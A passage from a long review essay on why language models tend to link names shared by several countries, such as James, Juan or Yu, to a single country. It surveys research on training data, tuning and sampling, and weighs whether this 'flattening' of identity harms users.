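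A multiple-choice question avoids this preference for a few fictional names. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, asked models "Which of the following names is most likely to be my name?" and offered a choice between a common American name and a similarly popular name from Turkey, Russia, France or Bangladesh. Gemma 2 9B chose the local name 60.7% of the time when only the language of the question indicated the country (guessing would give 50%), and 90.9% of the time when the prompt stated where the user lived. GPT-4o refused to answer 32% of the name questions that didn't state a country.

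Veselovsky and colleagues also measured how Gemma's internal numbers changed when a question about names began with a statement such as "I live in Turkey". When they added that change to the model's calculations for questions about which city the user lived in, the share of local cities in its answers rose from 42.6% to 66.7%. The model therefore seems to represent the user's country in a general way that affects more than its choice of names. If a first name can trigger the same change, it could affect answers on many other subjects, but the researchers did not test that.

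The questions can't measure how a model treats shared names, because each one contrasts a local name with an American one. For example, Sergey is the obvious choice over Bill for a Russian. A name popular in both Russia and the United States would make the question ambiguous.

The reverse direction can reveal that a model links one name to several countries, as with Lily, or to the wrong one, as with Kofi, but it can't establish which country the model would choose from the name alone. Suppose a model named 5% of the girls in its American stories Lily and did the same in its Canadian ones. It could still assume that every user named Lily is American, because it considers Americans more likely to begin with. To find out, researchers would have to ask a model for a few hundred names from each country and then, in separate conversations, ask it which country each name comes from.

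## Why one country prevails

A model may treat every James as an American because of the text it learned from, the way it learned, the settings used to select its answers, or the later tuning that made it an assistant. Nobody appears to have tested all of these explanations on shared names. Much of the evidence concerns food, famous people or rare names, and it doesn't always apply to a name like James.

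### Who gets written about

A model learns about people called Maria only from text, so it learns how often writers mention the Marias of each country rather than how many Marias live there. In the earlier example, half of an invented name's bearers live in country A, a third in B and a sixth in C. Suppose writers mention people in B three times as often, per person, as people in A or C. Then B accounts for 60% of the mentions, A for 30% and C for 10%. A model that learned this text perfectly would favour B.

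Some languages have far more text on the web per speaker than others. *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) reports each language's share of a 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that developers often use to train language models. Japanese has about 126 million speakers and 5.2% of the text, while Arabic has about 335 million speakers and 0.65%, so Japanese has about 21 times as much text per speaker. But these shares don't distinguish between countries that share a language. English makes up 44.8% of the snapshot, for example, but that figure doesn't show how much of the text is about Canadians.

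*Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence that uneven text leads to uneven output. The researchers used OLMo-7B, an open model whose training text anyone can search. They had it complete sentences about what a neighbour from each of 110 cultures was eating or wearing, 300 times per culture and topic. For each food or garment, they then searched the training text for documents that linked it closely to a culture. If one culture had a far larger share of these documents than the others, they counted the item as memorised for that culture.

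By this test, the model had memorised 46% of the foods and 26% of the clothes. Cultures that appeared frequently in the text had more memorised items, and some that appeared rarely had none. Items from the frequently mentioned cultures were also more likely to appear in sentences about people from other cultures. For example, the model described Korean neighbours wearing kimonos. Something similar may happen with names, if a model applies what it learned about a well-documented country to that country's neighbours. However, the prompts in this study stated the culture, so the model never had to infer it from a name.

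The amount of text also doesn't explain some of the results for shared names, such as the tendency to link Andreas to Greece. Common Crawl has about 12 times as much German text as Greek, so the name would have to be over 12 times as common in Greek text to appear there more often than in German text.

### When more text makes things worse

A word can also be too common. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, gave models the same passages in Arabic and English and asked them to pick out a name, dish or place. The table shows how often Meta's Llama 3.3 70B picked out first names correctly:

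| Names | Arab, in Arabic | Western, in Arabic | Arab, in English | Western, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's | 63.4% | 77.4% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Men's | 75.5% | 76.2% | 99.4% | 99.8% |

In Arabic, the model was much worse at recognising Arab women's names than Western women's names, but this was not the case in English. Unfamiliarity alone can't explain the gap, since the model recognised nearly all the Arab names in English.

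Naous and Xu trace much of the general gap in model performance between Arab and Western items to words with two meanings. The Arabic name of the dish makloube also means "flipped", while "lasagna" has only one meaning in Arabic or English. Western names written in Arabic letters seldom have a second meaning. Models did worse on items that appeared more than a million times in a large collection of Arabic web text than on items that appeared between 1,000 and 100,000 times. Many of the most frequent items were also ordinary words.

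Double meanings may explain the result for women's names, since many are also ordinary words, such as Amal ("hope"). But many men's names are too, such as Karim ("generous"), and the gap for men was under one percentage point. Naous and Xu examined double meanings in place names, not first names.

The study also covered words that Arabic shares with other languages written in the same script, such as Persian and Urdu. Models had more trouble with Arab places and dishes if the same string of letters was common in those languages. The effect was weaker for names, possibly because Persian and Urdu speakers use them as names too. But the study measured only whether models recognised a name, so it doesn't explain why advice for Ali leaned towards Türkiye.

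### Remembered people

A model may also link a name to a country through someone famous. In *You are grounded!*, Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord found this in earlier language models. A model could associate the name Donald with Trump even when nothing else in the text pointed to him.

In the follow-up to the nationality test, Inoshita used such memories on purpose. The method has GPT-4.1-mini recall real people with the same name or a very similar one, and then counts their nationalities:

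1. One prompt asks for up to four politicians, scientists, business leaders or other public figures, with their nationalities.
2. A separate prompt asks for up to four athletes or entertainers.
3. The most frequent nationality among these people becomes the prediction.
4. If the model recalls nobody, which happened for about 18% of the names, it predicts a nationality directly.

The method was right for 81.7% of the names, compared with 77.6% for the self-checking prompt. In a separate comparison, removing the recall step lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 75.0%. Removing only one of the two recall prompts lowered accuracy by just 0.2 percentage points, so either prompt alone worked almost as well as both. Inoshita concludes that language models are more reliable when they recall examples than when they reason from rules about spelling.

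But the names in the test come from Wikipedia, so some of the 6.4-point gain probably comes from models recalling the specific person, which wouldn't work for an ordinary user called Maria.

The method's errors show how a famous person can mislead a model about someone else with a similar name. It labelled Guillermo Cerda, a Mexican, as Chilean and Hussein Ali, an Egyptian, as Iraqi. In both cases the wrong answer was a smaller country than the right one. These are two of nine examples Inoshita gives of names that the method got wrong and the self-checking prompt got right. In most of the other seven, the wrong answer was a larger country.

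Large countries do have more famous people, but often fewer for their size. The table compares population with the number of people in Park's Wikipedia collection, for the pairs of countries that GPT-4.1-mini most often confused when it predicted nationalities directly:

| Larger and smaller country | Ratio of populations | Ratio of people in the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina and Uruguay | about 13 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
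| Russia and Belarus | about 16 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Mexico and Cuba | about 12 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| United States and Jamaica | about 120 to 1 | 170 to 1 |
| United States and Australia | about 13 to 1 | 6 to 1 |
| Argentina and Paraguay | about 7 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| China and Taiwan | about 60 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

In five of the seven pairs, a model that guessed in proportion to these biographies would favour the larger country less than the populations justify. The number of famous people could exaggerate the United States' lead over Jamaica, but not its lead over Australia.

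Counting biographies gives every famous person equal weight, but a few get most of the attention. Goethals and Rhue (2025), in *One world, one opinion?*, asked models in ten languages to name the most prominent figures in various fields, and a small number of people dominated the answers in every language. If much of the text about people called Lionel concerns one Argentine footballer, a model may link the name to Argentina even though many Lionels are French. If fame were the cause, we would expect the favoured country to vary from name to name, so fame does not explain well a pattern as regular as Canada's low figures for English names.

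### Rare names and names in pieces

Another possible cause is that models split rare names into several tokens. *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2021) examined 3,757 American first names in four early models. BERT, a Google model from 2018, had a single token for 62% of the names most common among White men but only 8% of those most common among Black women.

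Wolfe and Caliskan also took 1,000 sentences containing the name Taylor and replaced it with each of the other names in turn. They measured how much each model's internal representation of a name changed from sentence to sentence. Rare names changed less than common ones in all four models. They concluded that the models had overfitted, tying each rare name too closely to the few contexts where it appeared in their training data.

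Part of the evidence for overfitting was wrong. It came from comparing a name's representation at different stages of the model's calculations, and Wolfe (2022) reported a programming error in that comparison in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*. With the error fixed, the comparison's results no longer had a statistically significant link to how common a name was. The correction does not affect the finding that representations of rare names change less between sentences, but it makes the reason for that finding less certain.

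Names common among minorities are often also rare and split into several tokens, so the causes are hard to separate. In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) compared names that differed in only one respect, such as single-token and split names that were both typical of Black women. The number of tokens, race and, for most groups, gender each affected how BERT answered questions about social situations. Fine-tuning BERT on questions in which every group of names was equally common did little to remove the differences, so An and Rudinger attribute them mainly to the original training.

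Neither token splitting nor rarity explains why models link James to the United States. The name has the same token or tokens whether its bearer is from Ohio or Ontario, so splitting can't favour either country. Nor is rarity the reason, since the best-known shared names are among the most common names. Rarity could, however, make a model slower to adjust when the rest of the conversation points to another country. Splitting could also affect spelling variants such as Mohamed and Mohammed.

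Models don't always handle a name better when it is a single token. In the study by Naous and Xu, models did worst on Arab place names that were a single token, especially if the token was also an ordinary word.

### Whether training rewards only the commonest answer

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* that the way models learn is to blame. Training reduces a measure of error called the cross-entropy loss, which they say rewards a model for producing the likelier text and so erases the variety within a group. If they are right, a model would reduce a shared name to one country even if its training text were perfectly balanced.

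The mathematics doesn't support this. For each word in the training text, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to that word. Averaged over many cases, it is:

average loss = −Σ q ln p

Here q is how often each continuation occurs in the text, and p is the model's probability for it. The average is lowest when p equals q for every continuation. Suppose the text places the bearers of a name in country A half the time, in B a third of the time and in C a sixth of the time:

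| Model's probabilities for A, B and C | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 50%, 33%, 17% | 1.01 |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.10 |
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 1.10 |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 1.55 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | infinite |

The model can lower its loss by giving A a higher probability than B, but the loss rises again once A's probability goes above 50%. At 70%, the loss is as high as if the model ignored the differences between the countries. Always predicting A is the worst option in the table, because the loss becomes infinite the first time the text mentions someone from B.

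Some evidence suggests that real models follow the text in this way. According to *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023), one component near the end of a model's calculations moves its word probabilities closer to the frequencies in the training text. Removing this component made rare words more probable. This finding concerns overall word frequency, though, not the links between names and countries.

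A weaker version of the argument by Wang and colleagues may still be right. A model's loss is lowest when it matches the text exactly, but real models never match it exactly. A name that makes up one word in a million contributes almost nothing to the total loss, and its use in a small country contributes even less. A model with limited capacity reduces its loss more by learning common patterns, so it may never properly learn that some Marias are Portuguese. Even a model that matched the text exactly would reproduce any skew in the text.

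Wang and colleagues found that models gave less varied answers than human participants, but this can't show that the text-prediction loss was responsible, because all four models they tested had been through further tuning. They suspect that tuning explains why the answers of OpenAI's models were especially uniform. Testing the effect of that loss alone would have required base models, which have only learned to predict text.

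### Turning probabilities into one answer

How closely a model's answers follow its probabilities depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly the selection favours probable words. At a temperature of 1, the model selects each word as often as its probability implies. For any other temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If each country's name is a single token, the invented name gives these results:

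| How the program selects an answer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 64% | 29% | 7% |
| Temperature 0.2 | 88% | 12% | 0.4% |
| Always the most probable | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The model is the same in every row. Given 1,000 users with this name, it would place about 167 in C at a temperature of 1 and none if it always chose the most probable answer. Neither method gives it more information about which users are from C.

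But selection can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4 at a temperature of 1, and its answers still lacked variety. At 1.4, it produced nonsense, and its answers still weren't as varied in meaning as people's. Inoshita also used a temperature of 1 for the nationality predictions, yet majority voting hardly helped, which suggests that GPT-4.1-mini usually gave most of the probability to one country before selection.

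Asking for the most likely country may partly explain why one country prevails. A model asked this way may name the same country nearly every time, even if it would spread its probabilities over several countries when continuing a story about a person with that name. A single guess therefore shows which country the model ranks first, but not by how much.

### The preference for Japan

If the United States prevailed simply because models are trained on so much text about it, it should also come first when a question doesn't involve a name. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues tested this with 1,320 questions about culture, such as what values shape family life. The prompts didn't specify a place, and the model was instructed to choose one. The questions covered 11 topics, from food to politics, and the researchers translated them into 24 languages. GPT-4o-mini identified the countries in each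 answer, with 98% accuracy on the 264 answers the researchers checked.

The tests covered eight models from 2024 and 2025, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude, Llama and DeepSeek. The models mostly chose countries where the language of the prompt is official. Outside those countries, Japan came first with about 13,300 mentions, followed by the United States with about 9,500. Five models mentioned Japan more often than the United States, GPT-4o-mini and Command-R did the reverse, and Gemini mentioned both equally often. Even with English prompts, the models mentioned Japan 2,893 times and the United States 2,028 times.

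The preference depended on the topic. The United States came first for geography and the economy, and Japan fell to third or fourth place for politics and history.

To find out when the preference arises, the researchers compared base models with their tuned versions, using English prompts. Across eight pairs of models, the average number of mentions of Japan rose from 148 to 341, while mentions of the United States rose from 299 to 343. On average, the base models gave no usable answer to 243 of the 1,320 questions, compared with 13 for the tuned models. As a share of usable answers, mentions of Japan rose from 14% to 26%, while mentions of the United States fell from 28% to 26%. The researchers conclude that tuning sharply strengthens the preference for both countries, but the averages show this only for Japan.

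The OLMo models allow a closer look, because their developers also publish the version that follows supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from examples of good answers. The table shows the number of mentions at each stage:

| Model | Japan: base | Japan: fine-tuned | Japan: final | US: base | US: fine-tuned | US: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 64 | 130 | 163 | 97 | 520 | 566 |
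| OLMo-2 32B | 61 | 361 | 221 | 216 | 390 | 368 |
| Olmo-3 7B | 35 | 395 | 478 | 186 | 212 | 171 |
| Olmo-3 7B Think | 35 | 453 | 386 | 186 | 213 | 289 |

The largest changes came with supervised fine-tuning, but their direction varied. OLMo-2 7B moved mainly towards the United States, and both Olmo-3 models moved mainly towards Japan. This suggests that the outcome depends on the fine-tuning examples, which the researchers did not examine.

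The base models received a different kind of prompt, one with sample answers, and this could have affected the comparison. When the researchers gave the same prompt to three of the tuned OLMo models, the preference for Japan and the United States largely remained. The original training may still play a part, since Li and colleagues found that a model without this tuning described Korean neighbours as wearing kimonos.

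None of the questions included a name, and using Japan as an example of a culture is different from assuming that the user is Japanese. The preference for Japan could still affect names that Japan shares with other countries, and may be part of why models tended to link Jun to Japan. It can't affect James, because few people would expect someone named James to be Japanese.

The United States does not always prevail. In tests by Pawar and colleagues, it came first for English names, but Mexico came first for Spanish names, and Japan often came first when no name was given.

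### How the prompt's language narrows the choice

The language of the prompt had more effect on which countries models named than any preference for Japan or the United States. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues found that countries where the prompt's language is official received 31% of mentions for English, 66% for Spanish and 83% for Assamese, a language of north-eastern India. Models also named a wider range of countries in languages with more text in Common Crawl. The rank correlation between the range of countries and the amount of text was 0.84, where 1 would mean that the languages came in the same order on both measures.

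Many languages are official in several countries, and models don't treat those countries equally. The next table uses the counts in the study to calculate how often one country came up among all mentions of countries where the language is official:

| Language of the prompt | Country | Share of these mentions |
|---|---|---|
| German | Germany | 94% |
| Portuguese | Brazil | 80% |
| French | France | 78% |
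| English | United States | 63% |
| Spanish | Mexico | 41% |
| Arabic | Egypt | 22% |

Population may explain much of the result for Germany and Brazil, which have most of the people in their groups. It can't explain the result for France, which has fewer than a quarter of the people in countries where French is official. Many of the other countries are in Africa, where people also write in other languages and fewer people are online, so an imbalance in the training text is a more likely cause. That imbalance could also explain why GPT-4.1-mini labelled Francis Zé, a Cameroonian, as French.

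If names work the same way, the country a model links to Maria should change with the language of the conversation, perhaps to Brazil in Portuguese and Mexico in Spanish. The model would then link a Maria from Portugal to Brazil even when she wrote in Portuguese. Pawar and colleagues used only English prompts, so their results can't confirm this.

### Separating the causes for one name

Researchers could separate most of these causes for a name like James by studying the OLMo models, because their training text and successive versions are public. They could first count how often the text places a James in Canada, the United States and elsewhere. Then they could have the base model continue a sentence such as "James grew up in" and record the probability of each country. After repeating this at each stage of tuning, they could compare the probabilities with the answers users get under normal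 settings.

Suppose Canada accounted for 8% of the people named James in the training text but only 1% of the final answers. If the base model also assigned Canada a probability of 8%, the drop would come from tuning or from how answers are selected. If the base model assigned it 1%, the model would have failed to learn Canada's share from the text. Repeating the count without documents about famous Jameses would show how much those documents contribute to any skew in the text.

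## Why this counts as flattening cultural identity, and the objections

Pawar and colleagues use "flattening" to mean that a model links a name shared by several countries to only one of them. Other researchers use the word when a model portrays the members of a group as too similar. A model can do either without the other, so evidence that it does one doesn't show that it does both.

### Three ways to oversimplify an identity

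| Problem | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flattening across countries | Reduces the several countries a name belongs to to one | It takes every Maria for a Mexican |
| Flattening within a group | Portrays the members of one group as more alike than they are | It suggests tacos to every Mexican |
| Essentialising | Treats an identity as a fixed trait that settles what a person is like | It assumes that a user is religious because she is Mexican |

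A model could treat every Maria as Mexican and still suggest a wide range of dishes, including pizza, which people in Mexico also eat. Another model could identify each Maria's country correctly but always suggest that country's most famous dish. A correct guess therefore does not prevent essentialising. If a model correctly identifies James as Canadian and then responds as if he follows hockey, it may still be wrong about him.

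The main evidence for flattening within a group comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested whether language models could replace people in surveys. They recruited 3,200 participants in the United States and compared their written answers with those of models told to speak as a member of a particular group. The 16 identities covered race, gender, combinations of the two, age and disability, and included Black women, Baby Boomers and people with impaired vision. The four models were 2023 versions of Llama 2, Wizard Vicuna, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The questions covered what it is like to belong to the group in America today, political opinions, and whether a message was offensive.

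For each group and question, the researchers collected 100 answers from people and 100 from each model. They measured variety in four ways:

- the share of an answer's words and word pairs that occurred in fewer than 5% of the other answers
- the average distance between answers, after a program had turned each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning
- the total variance of those lists
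- how many points on a five-point scale the 100 answers covered, for example on how hard life seems for the group

The models' answers were less varied than people's on nearly every measure. Answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 usually covered only about three of the five points. When the researchers asked about being non-binary, the models often wrote about people ignoring their pronouns, as if every non-binary person had the same difficulty. One human participant, by contrast, described using both "he" and "they".

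The five-point measure is the weakest of the four, because people placed their own answers on the scale while GPT-3.5 placed the models' answers. The other three measures mostly agree, though. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because a hundred people who share an identity differ in many other ways, while a model received the same instruction a hundred times. But anyone who replaced survey participants with a model in this way would lose that variety. The result is convincing for these models, but they are now old.

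Wang and colleagues also found that a model's answers often resembled outsiders' imitations of a group more than what its members wrote. When asked about immigration policy while speaking as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 explained that it couldn't fully see the crowds at the border. When the researchers replaced the label "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre, the answers often came closer to those of Black participants. They chose names distinctive of one group, so a shared name might not have the same benefit.

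The word "flattening" fits shared names in one respect: people called James live in several countries, and a model that treats them all as Americans understates the variety in that group. But people called James don't usually think of themselves as a community, and Wang and colleagues' reason for calling flattening harmful doesn't easily apply to them. Wang and colleagues accept that condensing knowledge into a few answers can be useful. They think the harm comes from replacing people whom others have long portrayed as one-dimensional, such as Black Americans. Canadians have no comparable history, so anyone who thinks that a model wrongs a Canadian James needs a separate argument.

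### The argument, applied to three people

That argument has five premises:

1. A shared name belongs to several countries.
2. Given the name, the model acts on one of them.
3. It therefore misrecognises people with the name from elsewhere, which means that it assigns them an identity other than the one they report.
4. These errors fall repeatedly on the same groups.
5. The errors harm those groups.

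James, Juan and Yu are invented users. James lives in Halifax, Canada, and Juan lives in Lima, Peru. Yu grew up in London with a Japanese mother and a Chinese father.

The first premise is true of all three names but fits only two of the people, James and Juan, who come from countries where their names are popular. Yu has ties to both of the countries where her name is most familiar, and to Britain, where it is rare. Even a perfect count of the people called Yu in each country would record her as British, and a model that followed the count closely would almost never guess Britain. Pawar and colleagues mention that the names of immigrants and people in multicultural families may not match their upbringing, but their test assigned each name to countries and could not represent someone like Yu.

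### Whether the model acts on one country

The second premise is true by definition when someone asks a model for a single guess, but it is true less often when they ask for advice. About 12% of the replies to James leaned towards the United States. Across all shared names, Pawar and colleagues report a lean in only 4% of replies, compared with 7% for other names. It seems a stretch to say that a model flattens someone's identity when it usually treats them like anyone else.

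If James asks twenty questions and each reply has a 12% chance of leaning towards the United States, the chance that at least one does is over 90%. But the test probably overstates the rate for ordinary use, so the objection succeeds against the claim that models routinely treat James as an American when they advise him. It is much weaker against the claim that they occasionally do, and it doesn't apply to direct guesses.

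A second objection is that making the most likely guess is not prejudice. This is right in James's case, because "American" is the best answer for a model that knows only his name and has to choose. We wouldn't call a person prejudiced for making the same guess, as long as they dropped it when James mentioned Halifax.

The objection that models are only guessing the likeliest country is weaker for Juan. Mexico has nearly four times as many people as Peru, and the advice for his name leaned towards Mexico 4.7 times as often as towards Peru, which is roughly in proportion if the name is equally popular in both. But Spain has only about 1.4 times as many people as Peru, and the advice leaned towards it twice as often. These ratios are rough because the figure for Peru rests on about ten replies. The 12 Peruvian names that models assigned to Spain are stronger evidence against the objection,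 because Mexico would be a likelier guess than Spain for any name equally common in all three countries.

The defence fails for Yu because the likeliest single country for her name matches at most half of her family background and leaves out the country where she grew up.

### Whether anyone is misrecognised

If a model names one country for everyone called James, it must be wrong about those who live elsewhere. Nobody knows how often this happens to real users. Gautam and colleagues point out that the only way to find the error rate of guesses about people's identities is to ask those people. Pawar and colleagues took their names from lists and did not ask anyone about their identity, so their results describe what models associate with names. Gautam and colleagues consider such associations acceptable to study, but they reject drawing conclusions about real people from names alone.

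If everyone who shares a name gets the most likely label, the errors all go in the same direction, as with Y. Wang. Gautam and colleagues warn that leaving out ambiguous names doesn't solve the problem either, because it changes who is in the data. Researchers who study nationality face the same choice with shared names, and dropping those names removes the people a model is most likely to mislabel.

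Even with a survey, researchers would have to decide what to ask. Gautam and colleagues distinguish a person's own sense of identity from their upbringing, how they present themselves and how others see them. Yu might name a different country for each. If a model suggested a Japanese New Year dish to her, the suggestion would fit the Japanese half of her family. The model would misrecognise her only if it treated her as solely Japanese.

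James may not notice that a model has taken him for an American, because much of the advice would suit him anyway. He would notice if he asked when to order a turkey for Thanksgiving, which Canadians celebrate in October and Americans in November. Juan would notice if he asked for help with an Independence Day party, since Peru's is on 28 July and Mexico's on 16 September. Questions like these would make good tests because the answer is either right or wrong for the user's country, but nobody appears to have tried them with shared names.

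### Who gets the errors

The best evidence that such errors fall on the same groups comes from older tools that predict race or ethnicity from a name. Most of these tools look up how often people with that name belonged to each group in earlier records, and none of them are language models. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, compared such tools' predictions with how people described themselves. They emailed every author whose address was listed in sociology, economics and communication journals over several years, and 19,924 scholars took part.

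The most accurate of the four tools was wrong for 14% of the scholars overall. Its error rate was below 10% for scholars who described themselves as white, Chinese, Korean or Vietnamese, but ranged from 55% to 80% for Black, Filipino, and Middle Eastern or North African scholars and those who chose "Other". Gautam and colleagues leave out the "Other" group and give the range as 55% to 75%.

These figures overstate the tool's accuracy. Lockhart and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it matched any of the labels a person had chosen, so the tool could be marked right about someone of mixed descent after identifying only part of their background. They also left out names for which the tool made no prediction. The sample has limits too: only 14% of the people they contacted replied, just 73 of those in the analysis were Filipino, and the categories came from the American census although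 many of the scholars worked elsewhere. The exact rates could be quite different among chatbot users, but the gap between the groups is too large to be an accident of the sample.

The gap arises because Black and white Americans share many names, a result of the history of slavery, and white Americans are the larger group. A tool that chooses the most common group for each name will therefore label many Black people as white and make the reverse mistake much less often. A Canadian named James can be mistaken for an American in the same way, although that mistake has none of the same history behind it.

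As Lockhart and colleagues point out, more data won't remove these errors, because a tool that gives everyone with the same name the same label will still mislabel the minority whom the label doesn't fit. A single correction for each group wouldn't work either, because error rates differ within groups. The tool correctly classified Black scholars more often if a parent had a PhD than if neither parent had been to college, while the reverse was true for Indian scholars.

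A model that has only a name and must choose one country can't raise its success rate for Canadian Jameses without lowering it for others. Someone might object that these unequal errors can't be unfair because they are unavoidable. But that holds only when the model must choose a country, and it can suggest dinner ideas without deciding where James lives.

Evidence about countries, rather than race, supports the same conclusion about Juan. *How well does NamSor perform in predicting the country of origin* (2023) tested a commercial name classifier on researchers from many countries. The classifier identified most Polish, Pakistani and Vietnamese names correctly but did poorly on Nepalese and Tanzanian ones. The names it never matched to the right country were mainly Latin American. We would expect this where many countries share the same Spanish names, and the classifier would miss a Peruvian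 Juan.

The fourth premise is most convincing for James. Canada's figures are low across the shared English names, so he can expect the same mistake again, whereas random errors would vary. Juan is disadvantaged whether the model chooses Mexico or Spain. The model doesn't consistently favor Japan or China for the name Yu, but an answer that names only one of them is incomplete for a person with ties to both.

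### What models write once they have a country

How much it matters that a model links a name to the wrong country depends partly on how the model uses that link. In *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*, Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026) first analysed 500,000 very short stories that five older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, had written about Americans at school, at work and in their private lives. Half of the prompts involved two unequal characters, such as an American doctor and a patient in need. The researchers trained a model to find characters whom the stories linked to another country, then recorded those characters' roles.

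In the stories with unequal characters, people linked to other countries had the weaker role 8,919 times and the stronger role 145 times. Nguyen and colleagues emphasise this ratio of 61.5 to 1, but it largely results from the prompts, which made the stronger character American. A character linked to another country could hardly have the stronger role, such as a doctor, unless the model made that character Italian-American, for example. Italy accounted for 42% of the stronger roles, nearly always in stories where someone of Italian descent teaches another person to cook Italian food.

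The differences between countries are more informative, because the prompts didn't mention the other countries. The researchers grouped countries whose characters had similar roles. The last column of the table shows their measure of variety as an effective number of roles, calculated like the effective number of countries for a name, with a maximum of 150.

| Countries | Most common role | Share of portrayals | Effective number of roles |
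|---|---|---|---|
| India, Pakistan, Russia, Ukraine | New employee whom an American software developer mentors | 59.3% | 7 |
| Peru, Guatemala, Haiti, Kenya and four others | Patient whom an American doctor treats | 57.5% | 7 |
| Canada, Spain, Japan and 11 others | Friend who learns a skill from an American | 19.5% | 19 |
| Mexico, China and five others | Student struggling in a foreign-language class | 17.7% | 25 |

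The numbers in the last column depend somewhat on how many countries and stories are in each group, but 7 against 19 is a large difference. By this measure, the models flattened Peruvians far more than Canadians. Varied stories could still be implausible. In one story by Claude 2.0, a boy called Juan has just moved from Mexico but can't keep up in Spanish class.

Judging by the table, fixing flattening across countries could make flattening within a group worse, because a wrong guess can spare someone the cruder stereotype attached to their own country. A model that took Juan for a Mexican or a Spaniard would have a wider range of roles for him than one that correctly took him for a Peruvian. A model that mistook James for an American would put him in the group that usually plays the doctor or the mentor. Yu's likely roles would depend on which parent's country the model chose.

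In a second experiment, Nguyen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 Nano write 292,500 stories in which the stronger character came from one of 195 countries. Characters from a different country, always in the weaker role, appeared in 1.4% of the stories about someone from the United States and in about 0.05% of the rest. The pattern of main characters helping foreigners therefore largely disappeared when the main character wasn't American. But phrases such as "mango tree" and "bustling market" were still typical of stories about people from developing countries, while "final exam" was typical of stories about people from richer ones.

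All of these prompts stated a nationality, so the study can't show that a model given only the name Juan would write him as a hospital patient. Stories also leave more room for stereotypes than dinner suggestions do. The models are several generations old, apart from GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model from 2025.

### Whether the errors harm anyone

The fifth premise is the hardest to defend. If a model suggests tacos to Juan, he can ignore them or ask for something else, and some users like answers tailored to their background. No researchers appear to have shown that a wrong guess about a user's country caused harm, or to have asked users with names shared by several countries whether they minded.

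According to Gautam and colleagues, a system that assigns an identity to someone can damage that person's autonomy and dignity and fail to show them respect. It can also cause representational harm, which affects the standing of a whole group, for instance by reinforcing the idea that everyone fits into a few fixed categories. Their clearest examples concern gender. Lockhart and colleagues likewise cite research that links misgendering to worse health, and a finding that people consider misgendering more harmful when an algorithm does it than when a person does. We can't assume that being taken for the wrong nationality has similar effects, since a Canadian who is called American may be annoyed but seldom risks losing access to medical care as a result.

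A more modest complaint remains. If shared names are why some models gave fewer Canadian suggestions to people with Canadian names than to anonymous users, a Canadian James gets slightly worse service for giving his name, while an American James gets slightly better service. This is unfair even if the Canadian loses only a few seconds per reply, because the same people lose out each time through no fault of their own. The complaint holds only if the judge model's low scores for Canada are right.

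The possible harm also depends on what the model is used for. Juan is a common name in the United States, and a hypothetical hiring assistant that took an American Juan for a foreigner might question his right to work there. Nguyen and colleagues describe a real use in which portrayals of nationality matter. In 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security completed a pilot that used generative AI to train immigration officers through simulated interviews with refugees. An officer who had practised on twenty nearly identical simulated Hondurans might be less prepared to interview a real one. That would be flattening within a group, though, and the researchers did not test the department's system.

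Representational harm can occur even if James or Juan notices nothing. If models rarely mention Peru when they write for people with Spanish names, all of those people read less about Peru. Studies that only count words in replies can't show whether this changes what readers think of Peruvians. Unequal service is therefore the best-supported harm for shared names, though it is fairly mild in everyday advice.

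### When the test itself flattens identity

The evidence so far mostly treats a country as if it were a culture. In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) object to this habit in language technology research. They reviewed the stated limitations of 57 papers about culture from 2022 to 2024. Of these, 36% used nationality as the boundary between cultures, and 28% conceded that their stand-in for culture was too coarse to capture differences within a group. Writing about names, Gautam and colleagues similarly argue that researchers who classify people help create the categories they report on.

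Zhou and colleagues draw on sociolinguistics, the study of language in society, to argue that culture is something people do together and keep changing, so a fixed list of facts can't capture it. They illustrate how such facts arise with the word "pop", which many people in the American Midwest use for fizzy drinks. Using the word can show that a speaker is from the Midwest. The belief that Midwesterners say "pop" is separate knowledge, which other Americans share and which could outlive the habit. Statements about a group that researchers collect from the web are mostly beliefs like this. Zhou and colleagues conclude that such collections mainly contain stereotypes and leave out whatever people do without remarking on it.

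CANDLE, the collection behind the test by Pawar and colleagues, consists of statements like these, and their judge model could recognise a country most easily from a famous dish. Suppose a model offers Juan arroz chaufa, a fried rice that Chinese immigrants brought into Peruvian cooking and that people in Lima eat all the time. A judge might well label the reply Chinese, whereas it would easily recognise ceviche as Peruvian. Training a model to score better for Peru could therefore lead it to suggest ceviche to every Peruvian, which the test would count as an improvement.

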